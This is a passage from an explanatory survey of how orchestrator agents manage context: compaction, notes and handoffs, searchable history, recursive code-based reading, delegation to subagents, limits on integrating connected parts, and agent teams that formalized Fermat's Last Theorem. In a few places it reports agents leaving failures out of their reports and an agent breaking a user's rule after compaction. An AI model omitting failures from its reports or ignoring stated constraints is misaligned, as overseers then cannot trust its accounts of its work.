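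When Wang and colleagues repeated the email rule after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 of 100 sessions, so keeping a rule in view doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Their list of constraints, as they describe it, also only grows, so a constraint that the user later withdraws would stay in it alongside its replacement.

Teams that build agents for long jobs often have the agent keep notes as it works. The simplest version is a list of finished and open tasks. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a more structured version used in a system that investigates security alerts. An orchestrator called the Director writes short journal entries under six headings: decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions and hypotheses. The journal tool only adds entries. Every other agent receives the journal in its prompt, and Slack passes no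 message history from one agent run to the next.

Notes preserve mistakes as well as facts, so Slack has a second agent, the Critic, score each finding against its evidence. Of 170,000 findings, slightly more than a quarter scored below the level Slack calls plausible, and the Critic keeps those out of the shared timeline. Slack's system shows that an orchestrator can work from notes alone for hundreds of model calls, but Slack does not compare this design with any other, so it is unclear what the orchestrator would have gained or lost with its full history.

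A written handoff is a single-use note file in which the agent records where things stand, so that a new session can start from it with an otherwise empty context. A programmer writing on slhck.info prefers this to built-in compaction, which gave little sign of what had survived. Their handoffs cover the goal, the work done, the important files, the current state and the next steps, and end with a list of "undocumented gotchas", meaning constraints and dead ends that the agent found but never recorded in the project. Without that list, the next session is likely to repeat the same dead ends. A person can also read and correct the handoff before work resumes. This is one person's experience rather than a test.

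Written notes don't always help. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested files that describe a code repository for coding agents. Model-written files raised costs without significantly improving accuracy. The agents followed the instructions, and this caused much of the extra cost. The paper suggests that such files may be more useful in less popular projects, which often have little other documentation. An orchestrator's notes should therefore hold mainly what an agent couldn't find in the project itself.

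### Searching the old history

A harness can also keep the whole history in a file or database and let the agent search it. *PRO-LONG* (2026) distinguishes accessed state, which is in the agent's context at that moment, from accessible state, which the agent can reach through tools. The full history stays accessible, but the agent has to know there is something to look for.

This may explain why scores in Salle and colleagues' comparison did not improve when the harness saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. In Lin and colleagues' tests on LongMemEval, Qwen3.8-Max's searches also often missed part of the evidence when it was spread over several past sessions.

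*You don't need long context* (2026) applies the same idea to long inputs. It stores them as files, and the agent reads selected parts with ordinary shell commands. The paper notes that this turns a task with a long input into a task with many steps. That helps an agent limited by the length of its context, but it requires more skill at long tasks. Cutting the window from 256,000 tokens to 16,000 also let the same hardware produce 3.6 to 7 times as many tokens per second, depending on the model.

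### Handling text through code

A search tool still puts its results into the context. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduces a method of the same name that keeps most of the text out. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length, its opening and a way to reach its parts. The model writes code to inspect and cut up the text. That code can also loop over the pieces, call a model on each one and store the answers in other variables. After each step, only a short extract of the printed output enters the main model's context.

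Zhang and colleagues compared this with other methods on three kinds of question. BrowseComp-Plus has research questions about 1,000 documents, Oolong requires a count or comparison over nearly every line, and Oolong-Pairs requires the model to consider nearly every pair of entries. The scores are for GPT-5.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | Oolong (131,000) | Oolong-Pairs (32,000) |
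|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in files | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Compaction did fairly well when the answer lay in a few documents, but failed completely on Oolong-Pairs, where the answer depended on every pair, even though the text was only 32,000 tokens long. An ordinary coding agent with the text in files did as well as the recursive method on the research questions. The recursive method did better when the model had to read and combine everything, which resembles checking every part of a project against every other. The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries to save money. Oolong-Pairs has only 20 questions.

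The main model sees only what its code prints, so a badly written filter can silently drop entries. Zhang and colleagues found that a version that made no calls to other models fell back on keyword matching, which misses anything worded differently.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small reproduction with two open models and 20 questions per setting, found further drawbacks. On a simple search for one planted fact, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 100 percent in 3.6 seconds by reading the text directly, 85 percent in 89 seconds with one level of calls, and 70 percent in 345 seconds with two. On Oolong, one level of calls lowered Kimi K2's score from 86.6 to 60.0 percent and raised DeepSeek's from 0 to 42.1 percent. DeepSeek's gain is exaggerated, because it had found answers by direct reading but given them in the wrong format. Code seems to help when a model can't do the task by reading,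 and to make results worse when it can.

### Many agents with 8,000 tokens each

In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) removed the code and asked whether a model could learn to divide a long text by itself. The harness has two tools, one to read part of the text and one to start a fresh copy of the model on a subtask. No agent may hold more than 8,000 tokens.

Models used these tools badly without specific training. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 sometimes tried to read the whole text in one context, or passed on the original question unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the text but started so many agents that one test of 100 questions cost $300, and it still overcounted. Sandlund therefore trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, on worked examples of two strategies. When order doesn't matter, each agent splits its text in half and hands the halves to two other agents,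 until the pieces are small enough to read. The agents then add up the counts as they pass them back. When order matters, each agent reads one piece, updates a running result and passes it to the next agent.

| Oolong score by document length | 10K | 20K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole document in context | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Trained model, 8K tokens per agent | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

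The small model trailed GPT-5.4 on shorter documents and roughly matched it on documents longer than about 40,000 tokens, mostly because GPT-5.4's scores fell. With only 30 questions at each length, the nine-point gap at 160,000 tokens and the near-ties on either side of it could all be due to chance. The scores were also low, with both models slightly below half at 320,000 tokens.

On RULER, which mixes planted facts with harder tasks, GPT-5.4 stayed at about 0.95 while the trained model fell from 0.95 to 0.86. The trained model found every planted fact at every length, but on variable tracking, where each agent passes a running result to the next, its score fell from 1.00 at up to 40,000 tokens to 0.64 at 320,000. The drop is consistent with errors accumulating along the chain, though the training documents were also much shorter, at no more than 14,000 tokens. Short contexts appear to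 suit work whose partial results are easy to merge, but an orchestrator's decisions often depend on earlier ones.

### How much to keep for which agent

Most of these methods fix in advance what to remove. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, May 2026) presents AdaCoM, which learns what to remove separately for each agent. After every step, a second, small model can rewrite, merge or delete any message in the agent's context, or leave the context unchanged. Training changes only this second model and rewards it mainly when the agent's final answer is right, without specifying what to keep.

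The table shows each agent's accuracy on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, averaged over three runs, and the average length of its context after its manager's edits.

| Agent | Full history | Trained summarizer | AdaCoM | Tokens left by AdaCoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 26.2 | 1,900 |
| Kimi K2 | 18.6 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 3,400 |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8 | 32.2 | 36.7 | 5,200 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 7,000 |

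The better an agent performed with its full history, the more of that history its manager kept. The managers for the two stronger agents let raw search results build up and compressed them occasionally, while those for the two weaker agents compressed almost every round. Summarizing after every step helped the weakest agents and hurt the strongest. Yi and colleagues conclude that a stronger agent can use fuller records, while a weaker one reasons more reliably from a short summary, even if the summary omits some detail.

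The finding comes from tests of four agents, none newer than 2025, on search tasks alone, which is a small basis for a general rule. It differs from Salle and colleagues' results, in which the weaker model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the one hurt by early compaction, probably because Codex had to write its own summaries and wrote poor ones, whereas a trained manager did the work for AdaCoM's agents. A weak agent may need a short record but be unable to produce one. Since an orchestrator is normally the strongest model in its team, current models should probably compact late and lightly in that role.

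### Deciding now what will matter later

An agent has to write its summary before it knows what it will need. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as a game in which one player reads the whole history and writes a message of limited length. A question then arrives, and the answer has to come from the message alone. They prove that the shortest message that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest one that a person who has the history could send to someone who holds the question and cannot reply. A better prompt can't lower that minimum, and a wider range of possible questions can only raise it.

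Deployed compaction systems can preserve much less useful information than their space allows. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only ask whether an item was in the set. Its error rate on those questions was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter, a compact table of bits designed for such questions, did substantially better in the same space. A planner has a harder job because it doesn't know in advance what kind of question will come up.

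Suppose the shop's orchestrator compacts its context in the first week. It keeps the rule "Stock goes down at payment" but drops the reason, which looks like background: abandoned baskets would otherwise make the shop look empty. In the sixth week the customer asks for items to be held for ten minutes during checkout. The orchestrator now needs the missing reason to recognize that a short hold is harmless but an indefinite one is not.

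Salle and colleagues suspect that models write summaries to help themselves continue, and so leave out details they can continue without but need in order to continue correctly. Training can improve their choice of what to keep. AdaCoM's managers learned to record the task's requirements, open constraints, rejected candidates and failed searches. Without training, the same small model made the agents perform slightly worse on average than having no manager. But the question in these search tasks was fixed from the start, so the managers never had to prepare for requirements added later.

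Wang and colleagues' list avoids part of the problem by recording a constraint when the user states it, since recognizing a rule is easier than predicting whether it will matter. Slack's journal does something similar for decisions. But the record grows with the project. If each decision and its reason take 50 tokens, 2,000 decisions fill 100,000 tokens, and an orchestrator has to compare all of them with a new request to find conflicts.

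## How many parts one orchestrator can integrate

An orchestrator that writes down every decision will eventually have more notes than it can compare. Delegation slows the growth of these notes because each subagent keeps the details of its own part. But the orchestrator still receives a report on every part and has to know which parts affect each other. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of parts, so keeping track of them may limit the size of a project even when every report is short.

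### From the brief to the report

A subagent works from a brief, the message in which the orchestrator describes the job. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that a brief state the exact question, the sources and tools the subagent may use, the format of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator only has to supply an instruction and choose a model, though it can add context from earlier attempts.

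The subagent usually sees none of the orchestrator's conversation, so its work will lack anything the brief leaves out. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project in which agents write computer-checkable proofs and the orchestrator can attach notes to a brief, such as a list of statements that earlier work has shown to be false. Without that list, a new subagent might try to prove one of them. Garg found a similar gap in Claude Code. The main session had loaded instruction files for a particular kind of work, and Garg assumed that subagents would follow them too, but they did so only when the orchestrator pointed them to the files.

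Suppose a subagent building part of the online shop reads 50,000 tokens of code, test results and failed attempts, and returns a 2,000-token report. For ten such parts, an agent working alone would have 500,000 tokens in its context, while an orchestrator would have only 20,000. The orchestrator never sees the other 480,000, and some of them may matter. For example, the checkout subagent might find that the stock code sometimes returns a negative number, work around it, and leave this out of its report because its own tests pass.

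### What the orchestrator no longer sees

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested whether delegation lowers scores on a simple task. Four models looked up short lists of facts on the web, such as the publication years of five books. Either one agent did all the searching, or an orchestrator without a search tool gave the items to subagents and received only their final answers. On facts from before the models' training ended, the single agent scored 0.77, while orchestrators scored 0.77 when they had to delegate and 0.74 when they could choose. On more recent facts, the single agent scored 0.75 and the orchestrators 0.66 and 0.64, respectively.

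Some of the errors began in the brief. GPT-5 was asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, but told its subagent to find the year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent answered 2015, which is correct for the song. A single agent can make the same wrong guess, but it sees its own search results and can notice that they don't fit the question.

Other errors came from what subagents left out of their reports. When a website refused access to a page, single agents got about 73 percent of the affected items right, compared with 54 percent with forced delegation and 52 percent with optional delegation. One subagent could not open the World Bank's site and didn't mention it, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Instructing subagents to report such failures helped only a little.

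These results come from 2025 models working on lists of a few short items. The lists left plenty of room in a single context, so there was little to gain from delegating. The weakest model, from the Qwen family, did better with forced delegation in six of eight conditions. The study is good evidence of how information gets lost, but it can't show whether the loss outweighs the savings on a long project.

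An orchestrator can also take too much text back into its context. Garg's status checks, for example, copied in two whole transcripts. Garg observed the transcripts directly, but the orchestrator estimated how their cost ranked, and Garg didn't measure whether they made later decisions worse.

After that session, Garg wrote four standing rules for the orchestrator. It should normally start two to four subagents at a time, and consider merging tasks before it starts five or more. It should not fetch a transcript to answer a simple question, and it should not let subagents run commands that affect the whole repository while others are working. If two tasks need the same files, it should treat that as a reason to combine them. Garg tuned these rules to one kind of work with Claude Sonnet 5 and has not tested them on other models.

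### A rough limit on the number of parts

A simple calculation shows how connections limit an orchestrator. It is illustrative, and its inputs are round numbers rather than measurements. Let C be the orchestrator's usable context, r the tokens it needs for each part, and w the tokens it needs to describe one connection between two parts. Among n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If a fraction p of those pairs have a connection, the project fits when

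n × r + p × w × n(n − 1)/2 ≤ C.

The table assumes 2,000 tokens per part and 50 per connection.

| Pairs with a connection | Parts that fit in 200,000 tokens | Parts that fit in 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 500 |
| 4 percent | 95 | 414 |
| All | 58 | 164 |

Five times the context fits five times as many parts if the parts have no connections, but only 2.8 times as many if every part affects every other. In the million-token case, the 164 reports take up 328,000 tokens and the 13,366 connections take up 668,300. As the context grows further, the number of fully connected parts that fit grows roughly with the square root of the context size.

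A longer window therefore helps most when new parts connect to only a few others. The 4 percent row assumes that each part gains connections as the project grows, from about 4 in the smaller project to about 17 in the larger one. If each part always had four, a million-token window would hold 476 parts instead of 414. Calls between pieces of code probably follow this pattern in a well-organized program. A rule such as keeping card numbers out of the shop's database doesn't follow it, because any part that stores data could break the rule.

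Shortening the reports also helps less when the parts are connected. Cutting each part's report from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 doubles the number of unconnected parts that fit in 200,000 tokens, from 100 to 200, but raises the number of fully connected parts only from 58 to 72. If Garg's two unwanted transcripts had been 30,000 tokens each, they would have reduced the number of fully connected parts that fit from 58 to 45.

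How the orchestrator divides the project can matter more than the length of its context window. Suppose a project has 100 pieces in 20 groups of five, and pieces affect each other only within a group. If each piece goes to its own subagent, the orchestrator needs 200,000 tokens for the reports and 10,000 for the 200 connections, which is too much for a 200,000-token context. If each group goes to one subagent, the orchestrator needs 40,000 tokens, and the connections stay inside the subagents' contexts. This works as long as a group is small enough for one subagent to handle.

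*When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) tested this idea on coding projects. On one benchmark of complex projects, giving files to separate agents cost 60 percent more than working through them in order. Claude Code's agent teams were the fastest and cheapest on that benchmark but had the lowest pass rate, 16.3 percent. Giving closely related files to the same agent improved pass rate, time and cost. Garg, drawing on experience, similarly recommends dividing work by the knowledge each task requires.

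The formula probably overestimates how many parts one orchestrator can integrate. It counts only the space that connections take up, but the orchestrator's instructions, conversation and reasoning also need room, and usable context is shorter for combining facts than for looking them up. The orchestrator also has to find the connections before it can write them down. With 95 parts there are 4,465 pairs to consider, and in the 4 percent case about 4,290 of them don't matter.

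A larger shared record does not always help. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents working in parallel share a hub that records what each has established or ruled out. A hub limited to 32,000 tokens did better than one limited to 64,000 under every method tested for combining the agents' answers.

However, the formula assumes that the orchestrator needs every connection in its context at once. If it can look up the few it needs for its next decision in a reliable shared record, it can manage more parts than the table allows.

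### Layers of orchestrators

A project too large for one orchestrator can be split among several, each managing some of the parts and reporting to another orchestrator above. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) formally describes how this increases capacity. An agent that can read W tokens can take in at most W/m messages of m tokens each. If each orchestrator receives b messages, a tree with L layers of orchestrators can draw on b^L workers. With 100 unconnected parts per orchestrator, two layers could handle 10,000 parts and three layers a million.

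Connections between branches reduce this capacity. Suppose that 4 percent of all pairs of parts are connected, spread evenly over the project, and that each lower orchestrator manages 95 parts. Any two branches then have 95 × 95 = 9,025 pairs of parts between them, of which about 361 are connected. Practically every branch therefore affects every other, so by the same formula the top orchestrator can hold 58 branches rather than 95, which is still 5,510 parts. But this allows only 50 tokens for each pair of branches, and describing their 361 or so connections in the same detail as before would take about 18,000.

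The top orchestrator can therefore learn about most links between branches only from summaries. In the shop, one orchestrator might manage checkout and payments, and another the stock panel and deliveries. If both report that they are finished, the top orchestrator may never learn that both branches lower the stock count. Dividing the project so that most links fall inside a branch makes such errors rarer.

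Liu and colleagues also model what each extra layer costs. In one version, the workers all estimate the same number, and every agent above them averages the b estimates it receives. If v is the average squared error at one layer, the error at the next is

a × v + σ²/b, where a = (1 + (b − 1)ρ)/b.

σ² is the distortion each message adds, and ρ measures how correlated the agents' errors are. Averaging shrinks the old error, but each layer adds new distortion, so the error settles at σ²/((b − 1)(1 − ρ)). With b = 10 messages per agent and ρ = 0.2, that is about 0.14σ². If the workers' error is already lower than this, extra layers make the result worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that a single central agent is best as long as its window is large enough, because nothing passes through a second summary. They tested the theory in simulations, and joining different parts of a project isn't the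 same as averaging estimates, so their work is better evidence that layers lose information than of how much they lose.

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, found that extra layers lowered the scores of real agents. On AgentIF-OneDay, a set of everyday tasks, a team limited to four agents scored 71.8 when subagents could not create subagents of their own, 66.4 with a second layer and 63.2 with a third. On a set of research tasks, the corresponding scores were 55.2, 54.9 and 52.2. The everyday tasks divided naturally into only three or four pieces, so one orchestrator could easily handle them and extra layers could only do harm. The tests did not address whether layers help on a project too large for one orchestrator. Claude Code allows subagents to nest three layers deep and by default runs at most twenty at once, according to its handbook.

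### When a fresh context is worth a handoff

Delegation replaces the harm from a long context with the harm from passing information between agents. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should normally perform better. They use the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, which implies that a message an agent computes from its context can't contain more information about the right answer than the context does. An agent that used its whole context perfectly would therefore do at least as well as a team that passed the same information in messages.

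In a test on questions that take several steps of reasoning, single agents and teams had the same total number of thinking tokens. A single agent was the best option, or statistically level with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. In theory, a team whose members have short contexts could still beat a single agent that uses a long context badly.

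Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, work out when this exception applies. They treat a task as a chain of L steps, and the whole task fails if any step fails. The chain has no orchestrator, so each agent simply passes its work to the next. The model makes four assumptions:

- For a given context length and thinking budget, each step fails or succeeds independently of the others.
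- A longer context never makes a step less likely to fail, and more thinking never makes it more likely to.
- A single agent carries everything it has read, and each step adds k tokens. In a team, each new agent starts from a summary of s tokens.
- Each handoff adds a fixed loss h, which is never negative once the effect of the shorter context has been removed.

The model measures loss as −ln(1 − probability of failure), so that the losses of successive steps add up. A 1 percent chance of failure is a loss of about 0.01. Suppose the loss rises by λ for every extra token in the context, and the team hands off after every step. At step t, the single agent carries k(t − 1) − s more tokens than a fresh agent would, so it pays λ times that amount. Anchan and Sen call this the attention tax. Over the whole chain, its part due to growth adds up to λkL(L − 1)/2. The team makes L − 1 handoffs, and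 each costs h plus λs for reading the summary. Dividing both sides by L − 1 shows that the team wins when

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk).

Their example is an agent keeping the running balance of a ledger. With illustrative values of 400 tokens per transaction, 300 tokens per summary, h = 0.02 and λ = 0.000005, the formula gives 21.5, so the team does better from 22 transactions on. If a newer model halved λ, that point would move to 42 transactions. If λ were zero, meaning that length did no harm, the team would never do better.

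However, handing off after every step is wasteful. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is roughly the square root of 2h/(λk), which is 4.5 in this example. With the same figures and five transactions per agent, the team is ahead from eight transactions on. The best share of work per agent grows with the handoff penalty and shrinks as context rot gets worse.

In a small pilot, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b solved arithmetic problems placed after as many as 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. Wrong answers stayed between 3.5 and 6 percent at every length. The share of responses without the required final line rose with length from 0 to 25.5 percent, though most of those responses still contained the right number. The arithmetic results give no reason to divide the work among agents, but the failures to follow the instruction do. Repeating the instruction next to the question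 might fix the problem with less compute than adding a second agent.

The main experiment used real ledgers, in which some transactions referred back to an earlier amount only by its identifier. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7 percent below 2,000 tokens to 71 percent above 36,000. Applying the model to this curve and a separate measurement of the handoff loss gave a crossover of 10 transactions. Anchan and Sen then ran 100 ledgers at each of three lengths, with teams whose agents handled five transactions each. The table shows the percentage of ledgers completed without error, excluding percentage fees, which are wrong whenever an earlier balance is wrong.

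| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 50 | 61 | 69 |
| 50 | 1 | 6 | 27 | 24 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

The team did better at every length. It also got the exact final balance more often, 64 percent of the time versus 49 percent at 20 transactions, and 10 percent versus 0 percent at 100.

This is encouraging but limited support for the model. The shortest ledgers were twice as long as the predicted crossover, so the experiment didn't test the crossover. The estimate of the handoff loss was too uncertain to rule out zero. Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis after the runs had finished, which makes the close match less convincing. They also tested only one small model at a low reasoning setting, on a task that a few lines of code would do perfectly.

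Ledgers are also unusually easy to hand off. The balance, the open items and the last twelve transactions fit in a short note, but the reasons behind a project's decisions don't. Even if every step were otherwise perfect, a 2 percent chance of failure at each of 99 handoffs would leave the team with a 14 percent chance of finishing correctly.

### One agent against several

Controlled comparisons mostly find that a team's advantage over a single agent depends on whether the parts of the task can be done independently. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with matched computing budgets. In financial analysis, where agents can research revenue, costs and the market separately, a team with a central orchestrator scored 0.631, compared with 0.349 for a single agent. In PlanCraft, a test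 of planning in the game Minecraft, each move depends on the one before, and every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. One team had separate agents look up a recipe, check the inventory and craft the item, which a single agent can do in three turns.

On the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, the teams did 2 to 15 percent worse, though each configuration was tested on only 20 problems. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors spread by a factor of 4.4 when an orchestrator checks the results and 17.2 when agents work independently. They derive these factors from the tokens in the agents' records, and a direct comparison of error rates gives much smaller factors, about 1.1 to 1.3. *PACE* (2026), which pools results from many studies, finds that teams beat a single pass by one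 model in only 37 percent of 358 comparisons.

Yuan and colleagues explain the difference between tasks with a graph of the agent's steps. A step depends on an earlier one if removing the earlier one from the history would make the agent's choice significantly worse. They call a link a bridge edge if it is the only connection between two regions of the graph. They argue that an orchestrator should delegate only at bridge edges, because a single message can carry everything the other side needs. In the shop, a function that formats receipts might sit behind a bridge edge, but payments, refunds and abandoned baskets all connect the checkout to the stock code.

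Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing multi-agent methods, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The single agent solved 76.7 percent of a set of command-line tasks, and the teams solved 67.5 to 71.5 percent. On NL2Repo, in which agents build a Python library from a written description, the single agent passed 48.7 percent of the tests and the teams passed 41.0 to 47.4 percent. On everyday tasks, two of the three teams did clearly better than the single agent. When Yuan and colleagues examined the runs afterwards, they found fewer bridge edges in the coding tasks. Their own method, which delegates only at predicted bridge edges, roughly matched the single agent on the coding tasks and beat it on the everyday tasks.

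*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed study of coding. It tested the subagents built into OpenAI's Codex on 30 random program-rebuilding tasks from ProgramBench. The table shows the percentage of hidden tests passed and the average cost, with all three models' usage priced at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates.

| Model | Single agent | With subagents | Cost of single agent | Cost with subagents |
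|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | $5.50 | $14.30 |

The gains are small for the resources used, and two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from one task. On NL2Repo, Codex's subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 67.7 to 70.6, whereas the teams in Yuan and colleagues' tests lowered other models' scores.

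Integration seems to have taken up some of the time that the subagents saved. On NL2Repo, where hidden tests check each module separately, the team had passed 47.2 percent of the tests after five minutes, compared with 16.9 percent for the single agent. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so a team passes nothing until it has written the file that joins the modules. The main agent wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for an agent working alone, and the team had no early lead on ProgramBench.

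On the hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents helped more, but their average gain shrank from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Part of the early gain came from extra checking. A one-sentence instruction to explore the original program before writing any code raised a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent's average score by 6.7 points, though the median gain was 1.3. The same instruction did not help GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked longer before stopping.

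Lyu and colleagues also tested whether a long history held agents back by keeping them working for many hours on three of the hard tasks. They compared an agent that resumed its old session with one that started a new session every three hours and continued from the same code. The agent with fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons, although the final scores were close in five. In the sixth, GPT-6.1 Sol was rebuilding a tool that displays the differences between files. The agent that resumed its session spent the first hour on the one open item in its notes, syntax highlighting, and six hours later it passed the same tests as at the start. The agent with fresh sessions tried a wider range of the program's options and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour.

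At equal cost, a new team starting from the same code did no better than the fresh single sessions. Much of the benefit of subagents in these late stages therefore came from a clean context, which a single agent can also get by restarting. Subagents still wrote more modular code. On the file-difference tool, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team wrote 22 files and ended with a clearly higher score. On a compiler for the Solidity programming language, the team ended behind the single agent.

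In the random tasks, the main agent started a median of seven to ten subagents, far below the 58 fully connected parts that would fit in 200,000 tokens under the illustrative formula, so a lack of room for reports and connections probably doesn't explain the small gains. To find the limit on integration, researchers would have to keep adding connected parts to the same kind of project until the orchestrator began to miss connections, and none of these studies did that.

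## Large projects built by agent teams in 2026

In 2026, teams of AI agents finished several projects far too large for any model to read at once. The largest, a computer-checked proof by the company Axiom Math, runs to 43.1 million lines of code. At a rough guess of ten tokens a line, that is 431 million tokens, enough to fill more than 400 context windows of a million tokens each. No orchestrator could have held all of it in context at once, so something else must have kept the parts consistent.

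Most of these projects formalize proofs, which means rewriting them in a programming language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A proof written for people skips steps that readers can fill in, but a Lean proof can't have gaps, so it is much longer.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is larger than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked version, which dozens of Claude agents had written over 11 days in August. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about 6 billion output tokens. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems. If stating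 each theorem takes 100 tokens, a list of the statements alone would fill almost three context windows of a million tokens each.

In several failed early attempts, the agents had some success at first, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. Much of what they wrote was sound, though. The failed attempts supplied about 7 percent of the final proof's lines, excluding generated boilerplate, which comes to roughly 700,000 lines. So the agents could evidently prove things, and at least part of the problem was organizing the work.

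The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University designed for formalizing mathematics. Prove2Me keeps a dependency graph, which links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so agents can find useful work without remembering the whole plan. Suppose an agent wants to prove a theorem T and sees that T would follow from two simpler statements, A and B. It writes a proof of T that uses A and B, and adds both to the graph as open work. Another agent queries the graph for unproved statements that are ready, picks A, and either proves it or splits it further.

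The links in the graph are Lean proofs, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform. The computer can therefore check that A and B together imply T, even without proofs of A and B. The online shop's orchestrator has no such way to check, when it splits the work, that correct parts will add up to a correct whole.

The platform also kept each statement and its proof in separate files, so agents could work in parallel without editing the same text, and it stored a plain-language description of every statement so that others could find and reuse it. Any of these features may have helped, so the graph may not be the only reason the project went from failure to success. Tianyi Peng, who ran the project, also leads the group that designed Prove2Me. Still, a team needs such a record, because a longer context window would not by itself give one agent access to what forty others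 had proved in the last hour.

The timeline illustrates how news spread through the record. At 9:40 p.m. on the fifth day, the platform marked a key theorem of Barry Mazur's as proved. By 9:43, three agents had noted it in their reasoning.

Lean doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving or estimate how long the proof will take, so the agents also checked one another's plans. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, one agent had labelled a lemma as a few days' work, but another read the suggested proof and saw that it relied on a deep result by Kenneth Ribet, which the project had estimated would take months. The second agent then found a way to avoid that result in the case the proof needed. This took the wider understanding that an orchestrator is supposed to have,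 but here it came from an agent that happened to look.

People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and occasionally commented on priorities during the run, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents had a well-tested proof to follow, described in a 1995 account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, and they adapted 106 files from two earlier formalization projects. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate formalization of the theorem, compiled the code and ran an independent checker on it. In *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, he confirms that the proof is complete and says that it faithfully follows the early literature and adds no new mathematics.

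### The same theorem in 28.7 hours

In November, Anthropic repeated the project without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers running an early version of that model. The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as in August. It used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as in August, and its proof was a seventh as long.

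The agents did not start from nothing. Anthropic gave them:

- 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it, each with a one-line description;
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route;
- the definitions that the statements use;
- 47 lemmas that the earlier project had already proved.

Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access and its own branch of a shared Git repository. Agents submitted proofs to the main branch, where a grader checked them. They used a shared Postgres database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. The prompt instructed the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and instructed helpers to take any unclear task back to the lead. The harness sent the lead 19 messages, about one every hour and a half, giving the time left and encouraging it to keep going.

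The helper agents wrote an average of 2 million output tokens each, twice what a million-token window holds, so a typical helper must have dropped or summarized part of its history, or handed off some of its work.

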